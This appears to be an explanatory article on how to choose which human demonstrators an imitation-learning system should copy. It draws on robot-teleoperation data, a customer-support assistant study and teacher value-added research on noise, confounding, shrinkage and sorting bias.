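# Choosing Which Human Demonstrations an AI Should Imitate When Outcomes Are Late, Confounded or Noisy

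## What is being selected, and why outcomes mislead

Imitation learning trains a neural network to act as people did in recordings of a task, such as steering a robot arm or answering a customer's support question. Each recorded episode is a demonstration, a sequence of situations and the actions the person, called the demonstrator, took in them. The trained network is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. Because the policy gets its skill from the people it copies, someone has to curate the demonstrations by scoring them and choosing which to train on.

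The obvious way to choose whom to imitate is by outcome, meaning the result the work was meant to produce. A firm that wants to copy good salespeople looks at sales. This works well in some trades and badly in others, and the bad cases matter because the most common method of imitation doesn't itself check whether the people it copies are any good.

### Behaviour cloning copies everyone

That method is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the recipe in four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a form for the policy, choose a loss function (a number for how far the policy's predictions lie from what the demonstrators did), and adjust the policy's parameters until the loss is as small as possible. A standard loss is

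$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where D is the set of recorded pairs, s is a situation, a is the action the demonstrator took in it, and π<sub>θ</sub>(a|s) is the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives to that action. A recorded action to which the policy gave a 90% chance contributes 0.11 to the average. One to which it gave 10% contributes 2.30.

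The formula has no term for who the demonstrator was or how the episode ended. *CADET* (2026), a paper on training a system to route circuit boards, says that cloning "learns from recorded decisions without optimal-action labels". The usual justification is the assumption that the expert acts optimally, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states explicitly. That assumption is false for a crowd of mixed ability, but the calculation stays the same.

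Suppose a pupil gets a fraction wrong. In 60% of the recordings of that moment, the tutor gives the right answer at once, and in the other 40% the tutor asks how the pupil reached their answer. If a policy trained to imitate these recordings gives the right answer with probability q, its loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which has a minimum of 0.67 at q = 0.6. A policy that asked nine times out of ten might well teach better, but its loss would be 1.42, and training would move q back towards 0.6.

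*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves in general that pure cloning never beats the best demonstrator in the data if every demonstrator is equally likely to appear in any given situation. The policy with the lowest loss is then the plain average of the demonstrators' action probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the highest. When the demonstrators vary in skill, the cloned policy usually falls well short of the best demonstrator.

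A policy can partly avoid this problem by always taking the likeliest action instead of drawing actions in proportion to their probabilities. This amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and it played at around 1500 when it chose its moves this way. A second model, trained on players up to 1300, also reached about 1500, but a third, trained on players up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Voting helps when people make different mistakes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated 100 experts who each knew a fifth of a set of facts and made independent errors about the rest, and a language model trained on their writing got over 80% right. They also point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which a vote preserves. In the fractions example,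 most demonstrators give the answer away, so a policy that always takes the likeliest action would give it away every time.

### A person, an episode, an action or a way of working

Curation can select among people, episodes or single actions. Selecting among people means keeping everything one tutor recorded and dropping everything another did. Selecting among episodes allows for the fact that a strong tutor has some poor sessions and a weak one has some good ones. Selecting among actions can keep a well-judged question from an otherwise poor session. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists robotics methods of all three kinds: some estimate each operator's expertise, some score whole demonstrations, and some learn a weight for each pair of situation and action. *PGDG* (2026), a paper on generating robot training data, similarly distinguishes tools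 that filter whole demonstrations from one, SCIZOR, that prunes single steps.

The fourth thing one can select, a way of working, can vary independently of the other three. Two tutors of equal skill may teach differently, one by worked examples and the other by questions, and a training set that mixes the two methods can be worse than a set with only one. For example, if half the demonstrators steer a robot arm to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, a policy that minimises squared error will head for the middle. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that training on squared error may average incompatible strategies into one that nobody demonstrated. Policies that output a full probability distribution can keep the two routes separate, but someone may still have to decide which route the finished system should take.

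Outcomes are easier to assign to some of the four than to others. When a robot arm drops a part, the failure belongs to that episode, but an exam result reflects a pupil's whole course of tutoring. Judging a tutor means pooling many exam results, which is at least straightforward. Judging one session or reply means dividing a single result among everything that led up to it.

### What weaker demonstrators cost

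The standard evidence on how much the choice of demonstrator matters comes from RoboMimic, a set of robot recordings released with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Six people steered simulated robot arms remotely and recorded 50 demonstrations each per task. Two were experienced operators ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). In the Can task, the arm moves a drinks can from one bin to another. In the Square task, it fits a square nut over a rod, which takes more precision.

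Mandlekar and colleagues trained separate policies on each tier's 100 demonstrations and on mixtures of tiers. They tested each policy on 50 rollouts (trial runs) at regular points during training, then averaged the best success rates from three training runs. The table shows results for plain cloning, which uses only the current situation, and for cloning with a recurrent network, which also uses the recent past.

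| Training set | Can, plain | Can, with history | Square, plain | Square, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse (100) | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay (100) | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better (100) | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and better (200) | 76.0% | 100.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

On Square, plain cloning from the better pair succeeded more than twice as often as cloning from the worse pair. In the last row, adding 100 worse demonstrations to 100 better ones hurt the plain policy on both tasks but helped the policy with history, so a weak recording that harms one learner may be worth keeping for another. Each tier has only two people, so the gap between tiers may reflect differences in their habits as well as in their skill.

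All 300 recordings on each of the two tasks end in success, so outcomes could not have revealed these tiers, and a curator who kept the successful episodes would have kept everything. The operators differed in how they reached success, and above all in how long they took. Guo and colleagues used the same data to estimate how many demonstrations from the worse pair are as useful as 40 from the better pair on Square. With the usual limit of 25 seconds per trial, the answer was about 62. With 100 seconds it fell to about 44, because policies trained on slow operators are slow themselves and a short limit counts their late successes as failures. How much worse the "worse" operators are therefore depends a good deal on the time limit, although on Can most of the gap remained with the longer limit.

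On Square, a set drawn half from better operators and half from worse ones needed 13% more demonstrations than the separate values of the two halves would predict, and a longer time limit did not remove the excess. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, policies trained on the mixture succeeded in 47% of trials, while policies trained on the same number of demonstrations from the worse pair of operators alone succeeded in 52%. Guo and colleagues think a clash of working speeds could be the reason, which would make the problem more about how the operators work than how skilled they are.

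Newer policies are also less affected by data of mixed quality. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a diffusion policy, which can represent several distinct ways of doing a task, on all 300 demonstrations. The policy reached 79.7% on Square and 96.7% on Can. None of the selected subsets gave significantly better results than the full set, although the margins of error don't rule out a useful gain. Discarding any recordings is a significant loss when there are only 300, but it may matter less to a company with millions.

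### Customer support: the easy case

Outcomes can be a good guide under the right conditions, as one well-documented workplace shows. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large company that sells business software. Another firm had built them an assistant on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The assistant followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

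The assistant's builders used results to select training data both by episode and by person. They fine-tuned the model on past conversations labelled with outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and they gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Selecting by person serves a purpose that selecting by episode cannot, because good agents do many things that no label records, such as knowing when to ask a clarifying question or how to calm an angry customer. The best agents ask more questions before they offer a solution, which takes time early but saves it later. Giving their chats extra weight lets a model learn such habits without anyone having to name them.

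Finding the top performers was comparatively simple. The company assigned chats to whichever agent was available, with no further screening, so no one was systematically given the easy customers. Assignment was close to random, though an agent on a particular shift might still meet a particular sort of customer. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and by the end the company generally knew whether the agent had solved the problem. The researchers had 3 million chats, or roughly 580 per agent.

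Because the assistant was introduced gradually, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure its effect by comparing changes among agents who had received it with changes among those who had not. Resolved issues per hour rose by 0.30 from a base of 1.97, a gain of 15%. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%. Agents in the top fifth for skill resolved no more issues per hour than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell by small but statistically significant amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the best agents had little to learn from suggestions based on their own practices, and that the suggestions may have distracted them or led them to accept a quick reply instead of a considered one. Since top agents' chats are also used in later rounds of training, even a small decline in their work could spread.

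We would expect this pattern if the assistant passed skill from strong agents to weak ones. As further evidence, weaker agents' messages came to resemble those of stronger agents after the assistant was introduced. But the 15% gain comes from comparing agents with the assistant to agents without it. The study does not include a version trained on everyone's chats equally, so we can't determine how much of the gain came from choosing whom to copy.

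### Two hundred tutors: the hard case

Suppose a company wants to build an AI tutor and has recorded sessions from 200 human tutors, each of whom teaches 25 pupils a year, for a total of 5,000 pupils. The outcome it cares about is the exam result, which comes a year later. Like the support firm, it wants to give more weight to its best tutors. The support agents handled 2.4 chats an hour before they had the assistant, so each produced 25 results in under eleven hours. A tutor takes a year to produce as many, and the company then has to wait for the exam.

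Three separate faults stand between those exam results and a sound choice of tutors.

*Noise* is variation in outcomes caused by chance rather than by the demonstrator's work. If three of a tutor's 25 pupils are ill on exam day, the pupils' average score drops even though the teaching was no worse.

*Confounding* arises when something other than the demonstrator's work affects the outcomes and also differs between demonstrators. If the company sends its strongest pupils to its most senior tutors, those tutors' pupils will get high marks even if the teaching is ordinary. Education researchers call this non-random matching "sorting" and try to correct for it with value-added estimates, which adjust each teacher's results for the pupils the teacher started with.

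*Delay* is the time between the work and its result. Sessions recorded this autumn will have no exam results until next autumn, so a company that wants to train its AI tutor before then must rely on a proxy outcome, an early measure such as an end-of-term quiz.

The obvious fix for one of these problems tends to worsen another or leave it unsolved. More pupils per tutor would reduce the noise, but at 25 a year the company would have to wait years for them, and results from four years ago may not reflect how a tutor teaches now. More pupils also wouldn't remove the confounding. If the senior tutors get the strong pupils every year, a decade of exam results gives a very precise estimate of teaching and pupil ability combined, rather than of teaching alone. A quiz in December would shorten the wait, but strong pupils do well on quizzes too, so the confounding would remain.

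## Estimating each demonstrator's contribution from noisy outcomes

Suppose the company now has the exam results for all 5,000 pupils. To account for differences in the pupils each tutor started with, it can use a value-added model, which compares each pupil's result with the result a similar pupil would normally get and attributes the difference to the tutor. Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, trace the name to production economics, where value-added means the value each stage of manufacturing adds to a product.

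### From exam scores to an estimate for each tutor

A common version of the model has two steps. The first is a regression that predicts each pupil's score this year from last year's score and the pupil's background:

$$Y_{ijt} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{ij,t-1} + \beta_2 X_{ijt} + r_{ijt}$$

Here Y<sub>ijt</sub> is the score of pupil i, taught by tutor j, in year t. X stands for background facts such as home language or eligibility for free school meals, and r, the residual, is the part of the score that the regression does not predict. The unit is the standard deviation (SD) of scores across all pupils. In published models β<sub>1</sub> is usually between 0.6 and 0.8. If it is 0.7, and background makes no difference, a pupil who scored 1.0 above average last year is predicted to score 0.7 above average this year. If that pupil scores 0.9 above average, the residual is +0.2.

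The second step averages the residuals of each tutor's pupils to get the tutor's raw estimate. If a tutor's 25 pupils have an average residual of +0.30, they did 0.30 SD better on average than similar pupils with other tutors.

Most of the adjustment comes from last year's score, since it roughly sums up everything that shaped the pupil until then. It can't account for what people do in response to the tutor. If parents pay for extra help when their child gets a weak tutor, the help raises that tutor's estimate. The two-step method can also over-correct. If the better tutors teach pupils from richer homes, the coefficient on family background absorbs some of the effect of their teaching. Koedel and colleagues point out that estimating everything in a single regression can instead correct too little. Economists also dispute whether any of these adjustments fully removes the effect of sorting.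 We will assume for now that they do, so that noise is the only problem left.

### How much of an estimate is luck

A residual then has three parts:

$$r_{ijt} = u_j + v_{jt} + e_{ijt}$$

The tutor's lasting effect is u. A class-wide shock, v, affects all of one tutor's pupils in one year, for example when the exam happens to cover what they had just revised. The pupil residual, e, covers everything particular to a single pupil, such as illness on the day. Suppose that in the tutoring company the SDs are 0.15 for u, 0.1 for v and 0.6 for e. The figure for u is realistic for schoolteachers, for whom *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) gives a usual range of 0.10 to 0.30.

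Averaging over more pupils reduces the pupil noise, but only averaging over more years reduces the class-wide shocks. For a tutor with n pupils a year over T years, the share of the variance in raw estimates that reflects real differences between tutors is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2/T + \sigma_e^2/(nT)}$$

This share is the reliability. With 25 pupils and one year, it is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0100 + 0.0144) = 0.48, so slightly more than half of the variation between tutors' raw estimates is luck. With 25 pupils a year for three years, it rises to 0.73. Teaching all 75 pupils in a single year would give only 0.56, because they would all share one shock.

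Shrinkage uses the reliability to correct the raw estimate. The shrunken estimate is

$$\hat{u}_j = \lambda_j \bar{r}_j + (1-\lambda_j)\,\bar{u}$$

where r̄<sub>j</sub> is the tutor's average residual and ū is the average effect of all tutors, here zero. A raw estimate of +0.30 after one year becomes 0.14. This is the best guess at the tutor's true effect if both effects and noise follow normal distributions, because a tutor who scored that well was probably somewhat lucky.

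When every tutor has 25 pupils, shrinkage multiplies all the estimates by the same number, so their order doesn't change. The order can change when some tutors have taught far fewer pupils than others. For example, if we ignore class-wide shocks, a tutor with a raw estimate of +0.50 from 5 pupils has a reliability of 0.24, so the estimate shrinks to 0.12. A tutor with a raw estimate of +0.30 from 75 pupils has a reliability of 0.82, so the estimate shrinks only to 0.25. A company that ranked tutors by their raw estimates would prefer the wrong one, and tutors with few pupils would be overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of its list.

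A drawback of shrinkage is that it pulls the estimates of unusual demonstrators toward the average. An outstanding tutor with 5 pupils gets nearly the same estimate as a mediocre one, and only more results can separate them.

### What the company gains by choosing the top tenth

Suppose the company ranks its 200 tutors and keeps the top 20. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 SDs above the mean, so the true effect of the chosen tutors averages 1.755 × 0.15 × √λ.

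| | One year of results | Three years | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Average raw estimate of the chosen 20 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Their average true effect | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| How many truly belong in the top 20 | about 9 | about 13 | 20 |

After one year, more than half of the chosen tutors don't belong in the top 20, yet the company gets about 70% of the gain it would get with perfect knowledge. Most of the wrongly chosen tutors are good ones who fall just short, and only about one of the 20 is worse than the average tutor. These errors matter less when choosing whom to imitate than when awarding bonuses, where a mistake is unfair to a particular person. A policy cloned from 20 tutors blends them, so the quality of the group matters more than that of any one member.

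The raw estimates are still a poor forecast. After one year they imply a gain of 0.38, about twice what the company will get. If the company relied on them, it would be disappointed by its AI tutor even if the cloning worked perfectly.

### Error rates among real teachers

Errors on this scale seem to be normal in ratings of schoolteachers. In *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, Schochet and Chiang (2010) derived formulas for how often a rating system would misjudge upper elementary teachers when comparing them with the district average. In their simulations, the error rates were about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three, both for flagging a teacher who is actually average and for missing one who isn't.

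The tutoring example happens to give almost the same error rates for one particular task. Suppose the company tries to distinguish average tutors from tutors with a true effect of +0.12 by flagging anyone whose raw estimate is above +0.06. After one year, it would by chance flag 35% of the average tutors and miss 35% of the +0.12 tutors. After three years, both error rates would be 25%. If the better tutors instead had a true effect of +0.30 and the threshold were +0.15, both error rates would be 17% after one year and 5% after three. An error rate therefore means little without the size of the difference being detected, and value-added estimates are much better at finding outstanding tutors than slightly better ones.

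Another check is whether the same teachers do well two years in a row. Koedel and colleagues found published correlations between one year's estimates and the next ranging from 0.18 to 0.64, largely because the studies used different models. The correlations were 0.47 to 0.64 when studies compared all teachers with one another, but only 0.18 to 0.33 when they compared teachers within the same school, which leaves less real variation to detect. In the tutoring example, the correlation equals the one-year reliability, 0.48, because only the lasting effect carries over.

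A correlation between two noisy years understates how well one year's estimate tracks the tutor's lasting effect, which is what the company wants to know. In the example, the correlation between one year's estimate and the lasting effect is √0.48, or 0.69. This weakens the critics' argument that such year-to-year figures make value-added too unstable for serious decisions. Koedel and colleagues cite work by Staiger and Kane that finds the same gap among real teachers, whose results in one year predict their career performance better than they predict the following year's. They also report that performance measures for salespeople, securities analysts, sewing-machine operators and baseball players are about as stable as those for teachers, so someone selecting demonstrators in another trade should expect similar instability.

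More years of results help predict a teacher's future performance, but according to the review, Goldhaber and Hansen found that going beyond three years adds little. One likely reason is that teachers change, so old results reflect somewhat different teaching.

### Teachers who seem to make children taller

All of these calculations depend on knowing how large the class-wide shocks are, but many practical systems leave these shocks out. Bitler and colleagues illustrated the risk by estimating teachers' effects on their pupils' height, which teachers can't plausibly influence.

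Researchers used records of more than 360,000 fourth and fifth graders in New York City's public schools, which measured students' height every year. In a standard model with no term for class-wide shocks, the SD of fourth-grade teachers' "effects" on height was 0.22, or about two-thirds of an inch. The same kind of model gave 0.29 for mathematics and 0.26 for reading. Judging by effect size alone, teachers would seem to matter almost as much for height as for reading.

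Sorting did not seem to explain teachers' apparent effects on height. More than 60% of the schools seemed to group pupils by earlier achievement, but there was little sign that they grouped them by height. Pupil-level chance did not fully explain the effects either. When Bitler and colleagues randomly reassigned pupils to teachers 499 times, the spread of effects was reliably smaller than in the real data. The best clue came from following teachers over time. A teacher's effect on mathematics in one year predicted the effect in the next, while the correlation between years for height was close to zero.

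So something had shifted the measured heights of whole classes together, for one year only. The same pattern appeared in a national sample of younger children measured by trained assessors, so it probably wasn't due to careless measurement by the physical education teachers who usually measured the New York children. Whatever the cause, the average teacher in the New York data had only two years of classes, too few for such shocks to cancel out. Models that separated lasting effects from one-year shocks correctly estimated teachers' effect on height as zero.

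The tutoring company would make the same mistake if it had only one year of results and treated all differences between tutors beyond pupil-level noise as real. It would estimate the SD of tutor effects at 0.18 instead of 0.15 and the reliability at 0.69 instead of 0.48. It would then shrink a raw estimate of +0.30 to 0.21, when the correct figure is 0.14.

With two or more years of data per tutor, the company can avoid this. Class-wide shocks don't repeat, so the covariance between a tutor's average residuals in successive years estimates σ<sub>u</sub>², the variance of the lasting effects. However, the method treats every one-year change as noise, including real ones. This may not matter to a school deciding which teachers to keep, because it wants to know how they will do in future. It matters more to someone choosing recordings, because if a tutor taught unusually well last year, those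 sessions are worth copying even if the tutor never teaches that well again. The company can't tell from exam results alone whether a good year came from good teaching or a lucky exam. Koedel and colleagues suggest that testing the same material several times on different days could help separate the two.

### Unequal noise and uncertain ranks

The shrinkage formula also assumes that pupils' progress varies by the same amount around each tutor's average. But some tutors may get similar progress from all their pupils, while others get a lot from some and little from the rest. Ho (2026) notes that the usual method still shrinks the estimates for all teachers with the same number of pupils by the same proportion.

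Suppose two tutors each have 25 pupils, one year of results and a raw estimate of +0.30, but the pupil residuals have an SD of 0.4 for one tutor and 0.8 for the other. The correct shrunken estimates are 0.17 and 0.12. A formula that assumes an SD of 0.6 for every tutor gives 0.14 for both.

Results from 25 pupils give only a rough estimate of a tutor's variance. Ho found that treating such estimates as exact can be substantially worse than the best available method, as can assuming that all teachers' results are equally noisy. Ho's alternative estimates each teacher's average and variance together, using data from all the other teachers to make both estimates more stable. It assumes that pupils' results are normally distributed around their teacher's average. In an application to real teachers, Ho found that allowing for unequal noise was crucial for estimating teacher quality and detecting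 low performers.

Knowing the spread also lets the company choose tutors for a particular kind of pupil. Ho proposes comparing teachers by how a pupil near the bottom would do with each. Suppose one tutor has a true average effect of zero and a pupil SD of 0.4, and another has an average effect of +0.30 and an SD of 0.8. A pupil at the tenth percentile would end up 0.51 below expectation with the first and 0.73 below with the second. If the AI tutor is meant for struggling pupils, the company should prefer the first tutor, despite the lower average.

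Ranks are even less certain than the estimates behind them, because so many tutors are close together. The tutor who ranks 20th of 200 after one year has a raw estimate of about +0.28, which shrinks to 0.13. There is a 90% chance that this tutor's true rank is between 4th and 123rd. For a tutor who ranks 20th on three years of results, the range is still 5th to 80th.

The right ranking also depends on which kind of error does the most harm. The estimate for the tutor with +0.50 from 5 pupils shrank to 0.12, while the estimate for a third tutor, with +0.17 from 75 pupils, shrinks to 0.14. The third tutor is the better choice on average. But the first has a 29% chance of truly belonging in the top tenth, against 20% for the third, because the first tutor's true effect is much less certain and could still be very high. A talent scout might take the first tutor. A company that wants the best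 average among the people it copies should use the shrunken estimates and take the third.

Statisticians now treat three problems as separate. Ho says that Gu and Koenker (2023) study how to identify the members of a relative group, such as the bottom tenth, and that Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) study how to assign ranks under different penalties for error. Ho's own result concerns a fixed standard, such as "no worse than average". If a mistake is more serious the further the teacher is from the standard, the best rule is to compare the teacher's optimal shrunken estimate with that standard.

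### When the top scorer is not the best bet

Denrell and Liu (2012) showed that the people with the very best results may be less skilled than those just below them. The tutor with the highest score is therefore not always the best one to copy, although that has been true so far among tutors with equally reliable results.

In their model, early success makes later success more likely. Performance depends on skill and on how strongly early luck reinforces itself, which varies more between people than skill does. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, explain that the top performers are therefore likely to be the people whose early luck was reinforced most. According to The Independent's *Coming second place means you win in the end, according to scientist*, the simulation had five million players and 50 rounds, and the top finishers were about five percentage points less skilled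 than players further down.

The same kind of reversal can occur in a modified version of the tutoring example. Suppose 20 of the 200 tutors get their pupils through recommendations, so that an early success brings in keener pupils and an early failure drives them away. These tutors are as skilled as the others on average, but the SD of their results due to luck is 0.5, compared with 0.16 for everyone else. The company doesn't know which tutors they are. A tutor with a raw estimate of +0.5 has a 29% chance of being one of them and an expected true effect of 0.18. At +0.8, the chance rises to 93% and the expected effect falls to 0.09. If the company could identify the 20 tutors, it could shrink their results far more heavily than the others', and the problem would largely disappear.

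Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, worked out when repeated selection on performance goes wrong. They simulated 50 firms, each with an even chance of being skilled, whose performance was the sum of skill and luck. Each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When each firm drew its luck only once, the share of skilled firms kept rising if luck was normally distributed. If luck came from a distribution with very long tails, in which enormous values are fairly common, the share rose at first and then fell back towards a half, and firms that had lasted 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had lasted 20. But when firms drew new luck every period, selection worked even with long tails, because each period gave new evidence of skill.

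Long tails in the results are therefore not enough to justify passing over the top scorers. They may come from skill, if a few tutors really are exceptional. A result known as Tweedie's formula, which Ho extends to unequal noise, is useful here. If the noise is normal and its variance, s², is the same for every tutor, the best estimate of a tutor's true effect is

$$\hat{u}_j = \bar{r}_j + s^2\,\frac{d}{d\bar{r}}\log f(\bar{r}_j)$$

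where f is the density of raw estimates across all tutors. If f is normal, this reduces to ordinary shrinkage. If f has a long upper tail, it falls away more gently there, so the correction is proportionally smaller and the top scorers keep more of their lead. With normal luck and a few exceptional tutors, a company should thus trust extreme results more than ordinary shrinkage does. With ordinary tutors and long-tailed luck, it should trust them less. One year of averages may look the same in both cases. A second year will help to tell them apart if luck starts afresh, but not if early luck has changed which pupils a tutor gets.

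The reversal seems to hold in real data from the music charts. Liu and Tsay describe an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45 on average, while the acts with the best predicted next single had peaked between 22 and 30. But "copy the second best" isn't a general rule. In a later model of academic citations, Liu and Tsay found the dip among papers with moderately high counts rather than at the top.

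A reversal seems unlikely in the exam results from the original tutoring example, because marks have a maximum, each estimate averages 25 pupils, and one pupil's good luck does little to help the next. The danger is greater in work where success brings more or better customers. A salesperson, for example, may be given the largest accounts after one good year. In such work, a company should find out how its top performers got their customers before giving their recordings extra weight.

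## The dispute over bias in teacher value-added

The calculations so far assumed that adjusting for last year's scores and family background fully removes the effect of sorting. Economists have argued since 2010 about whether this is true for schoolteachers. Jesse Rothstein finds a moderate bias, while Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff find almost none. The dispute mattered in practice because American school districts had begun to evaluate teachers by value-added. Chetty and Rothstein testified on opposite sides of a Californian lawsuit over poor pupils' access to good teachers.

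### Why more years of results do not remove sorting

A value-added model can adjust only for what someone has recorded. Suppose some tutors' pupils get more help at home than others', in ways that neither last year's scores nor the background data capture. The residual then has a fourth part:

$$r_{ijt} = u_j + b_j + v_{jt} + e_{ijt}$$

Here b is the lasting advantage or disadvantage that a tutor gets from the pupils' home support. Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, gives a similar example from schools, where a teacher known for handling hyperactive children may get them year after year. Unlike class-wide shocks and pupil noise, b persists across years, so it ends up in the estimate of the tutor's skill.

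Suppose b has an SD of 0.08 and is unrelated to skill. With unlimited years of results, the company would know u + b exactly for each tutor. This sum has an SD of √(0.15² + 0.08²) = 0.17, so the top 20 tutors would have an average u + b of 1.755 × 0.17 = 0.30. But skill accounts for only 78% of the variance (0.0225 out of 0.0289), so their average true effect would be 0.23.

| Years of results | Average true effect of the chosen 20, no sorting | With sorting on home support |
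|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 0.26 | 0.23 |

With one year of results, the sorting of students makes little difference because most of the error comes from noise. As more years reduce the noise, sorting becomes the main limit on accuracy. Even an unlimited number of years with sorting would be slightly less informative than four years without it.

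Unrecorded differences between pupils bias value-added estimates only if they affect who teaches whom. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger, in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*, point out that if principals can't see a pupil's motivation or the parents' involvement when they make up classes, leaving these out of the model adds noise but no bias. A tutoring company whose software matches pupils to tutors by entry test and postcode has both in its records and can adjust for them. If parents ask for a tutor by name, or a manager who has met the family makes the match, the match depends on information that isn't in the records. Schools take account of parents' requests and principals' impressions, so the dispute is about how much bias these cause once the model includes last year's scores.

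### Can next year's teacher change last year's scores?

Rothstein's *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010) began the dispute with a simple check. A fifth-grade teacher can't affect what pupils learned in fourth grade, so if a value-added model shows that fifth-grade teachers have "effects" on fourth-grade gains, something other than teaching is producing them. Rothstein tried three widely used models on data from North Carolina, and all three showed large effects of this kind.

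A failure like this could signal a real problem. Pupils who gain an unusual amount in fourth grade, partly by luck, tend to fall back in fifth. If a principal puts many of them in one class, their new teacher will look worse than he or she is.

In *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"*, Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012) found that the test produces large effects of future teachers even when pupils are assigned to classrooms at random. The test can reveal that schools group pupils by earlier results, but this grouping doesn't bias the estimates if the model already adjusts for whatever the school grouped pupils by. Rothstein accepted part of this, and wrote to Chetty and his colleagues that the findings were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias. Rothstein was worried about sorting on things that nobody had recorded.

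### What happens when a teacher moves

To look for that kind of sorting, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, needed a measure of bias that didn't depend on listing its causes. They used forecast bias:

$$B = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,\hat{u})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{u})}$$

The fraction is the slope from a regression of true effects on predicted ones. If teachers whom the model rates 0.10 higher raise scores by 0.10 more on average, the slope is 1 and forecast bias is zero. In the tutoring example with home support, the slope is 0.78, so forecast bias is 22%.

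Random assignment of pupils would measure the slope directly, but earlier experiments were too small to rule out a bias of up to 50% in some cases. Chetty and his colleagues used staff changes instead. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes, and one teacher is replaced by another whose predicted value-added is 0.30 higher. The grade's average should rise by 0.10. If it rises by only 0.08, forecast bias is 20%. Because the comparison uses the grade's average, it doesn't matter which pupils the principal puts in the new teacher's class.

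They applied this to New York City's records of about 2.5 million children and 18 million test scores from 1989 to 2009. They predicted each teacher's effect from years other than the two they were comparing, so that one lucky class couldn't raise both the prediction and the result. The slope was 0.974, with a standard error of 0.033 (the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate). The estimated forecast bias was therefore 2.6%, though the true bias could be zero and is unlikely to exceed 9.1%.

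The raw averages also show this pattern. When a teacher from the top 5% of new arrivals joined a grade, the grade's average score rose by 0.042 SD that year, as the model predicted. The same pupils' scores from the year before rose by only 0.008 SD.

The design fails if the pupils change at the same time as the staff, for example when a neighbourhood gets richer and its schools attract better teachers. Chetty and colleagues thought this unlikely from one year to the next, since few families move because one teacher leaves. Using tax records, they found that changes in staff were unrelated to changes in parents' income and other family characteristics.

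They also repeated the test on simpler models, which makes their paper useful to anyone deciding what data to collect.

| What the model adjusts for | Forecast bias |
|---|---|
| Earlier scores, background, class and school averages | 2.6% |
| Pupil's scores last year in maths and English | 4.8% |
| Pupil's score last year in the same subject only | 10.2% |
| Everything in the first row except earlier scores | 45.4% |
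| Only year and grade | 66% |

Controlling for last year's scores accounts for nearly all of the reduction in bias. If a tutoring company knew its pupils' family backgrounds but did not test them on arrival, its estimates of tutors' effects might have a forecast bias of around 45%. If that bias were unrelated to skill, the top 20 tutors would have an average true effect of only 0.19, however many years of results the company had.

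Bacher-Hicks and colleagues repeated the study with seven years of data on more than 58,000 teachers in Los Angeles. The slope was 1.030 (standard error 0.044), although teachers' effects varied much more there than in New York. The SD of their effects on elementary maths was 0.29 in Los Angeles and 0.16 in New York.

They also checked whether a teacher's results in one school predict results in another, which matters to anyone who plans to use a person's methods in a new setting. The slope was 1.05 for evidence from the same school and 0.82 for the additional evidence from other schools. The gap could be due to chance, so the data are consistent with skill transferring either fully or with a small loss.

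### The North Carolina critique

Rothstein (2017) ran the same analysis on North Carolina's schools and got nearly the same answer, a slope of 1.030 with a standard error of 0.021. Rothstein then replaced the pupils' current scores with their scores from the year before. New teachers can't have changed those scores, so the slope should have been zero. It was 0.144, estimated far too precisely for the difference from zero to be chance. When the predicted value-added of a grade's teachers rose by 0.10, the pupils arriving in that grade had already scored 0.014 higher. New York and Los Angeles showed the same pattern.

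Much of it seemed to come from missing classrooms. The original analysis left out teachers who appear in the data for only one year, along with their classes, because there were no other years from which to predict their value-added. Better teachers tend to get stronger pupils, so leaving out a strong teacher's class lowers both the grade's predicted value-added and its average score. This brings back the sorting within schools that the design was meant to avoid.

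Rothstein found that adjusting for the previous year's scores lowered the slope from 1.030 to 0.933. Putting the missing teachers back in, with an assumed value-added of zero (the average), lowered it to 0.904 alone. Making both changes lowered it to 0.860. Rothstein settled on about 0.85, or a forecast bias of 15%.

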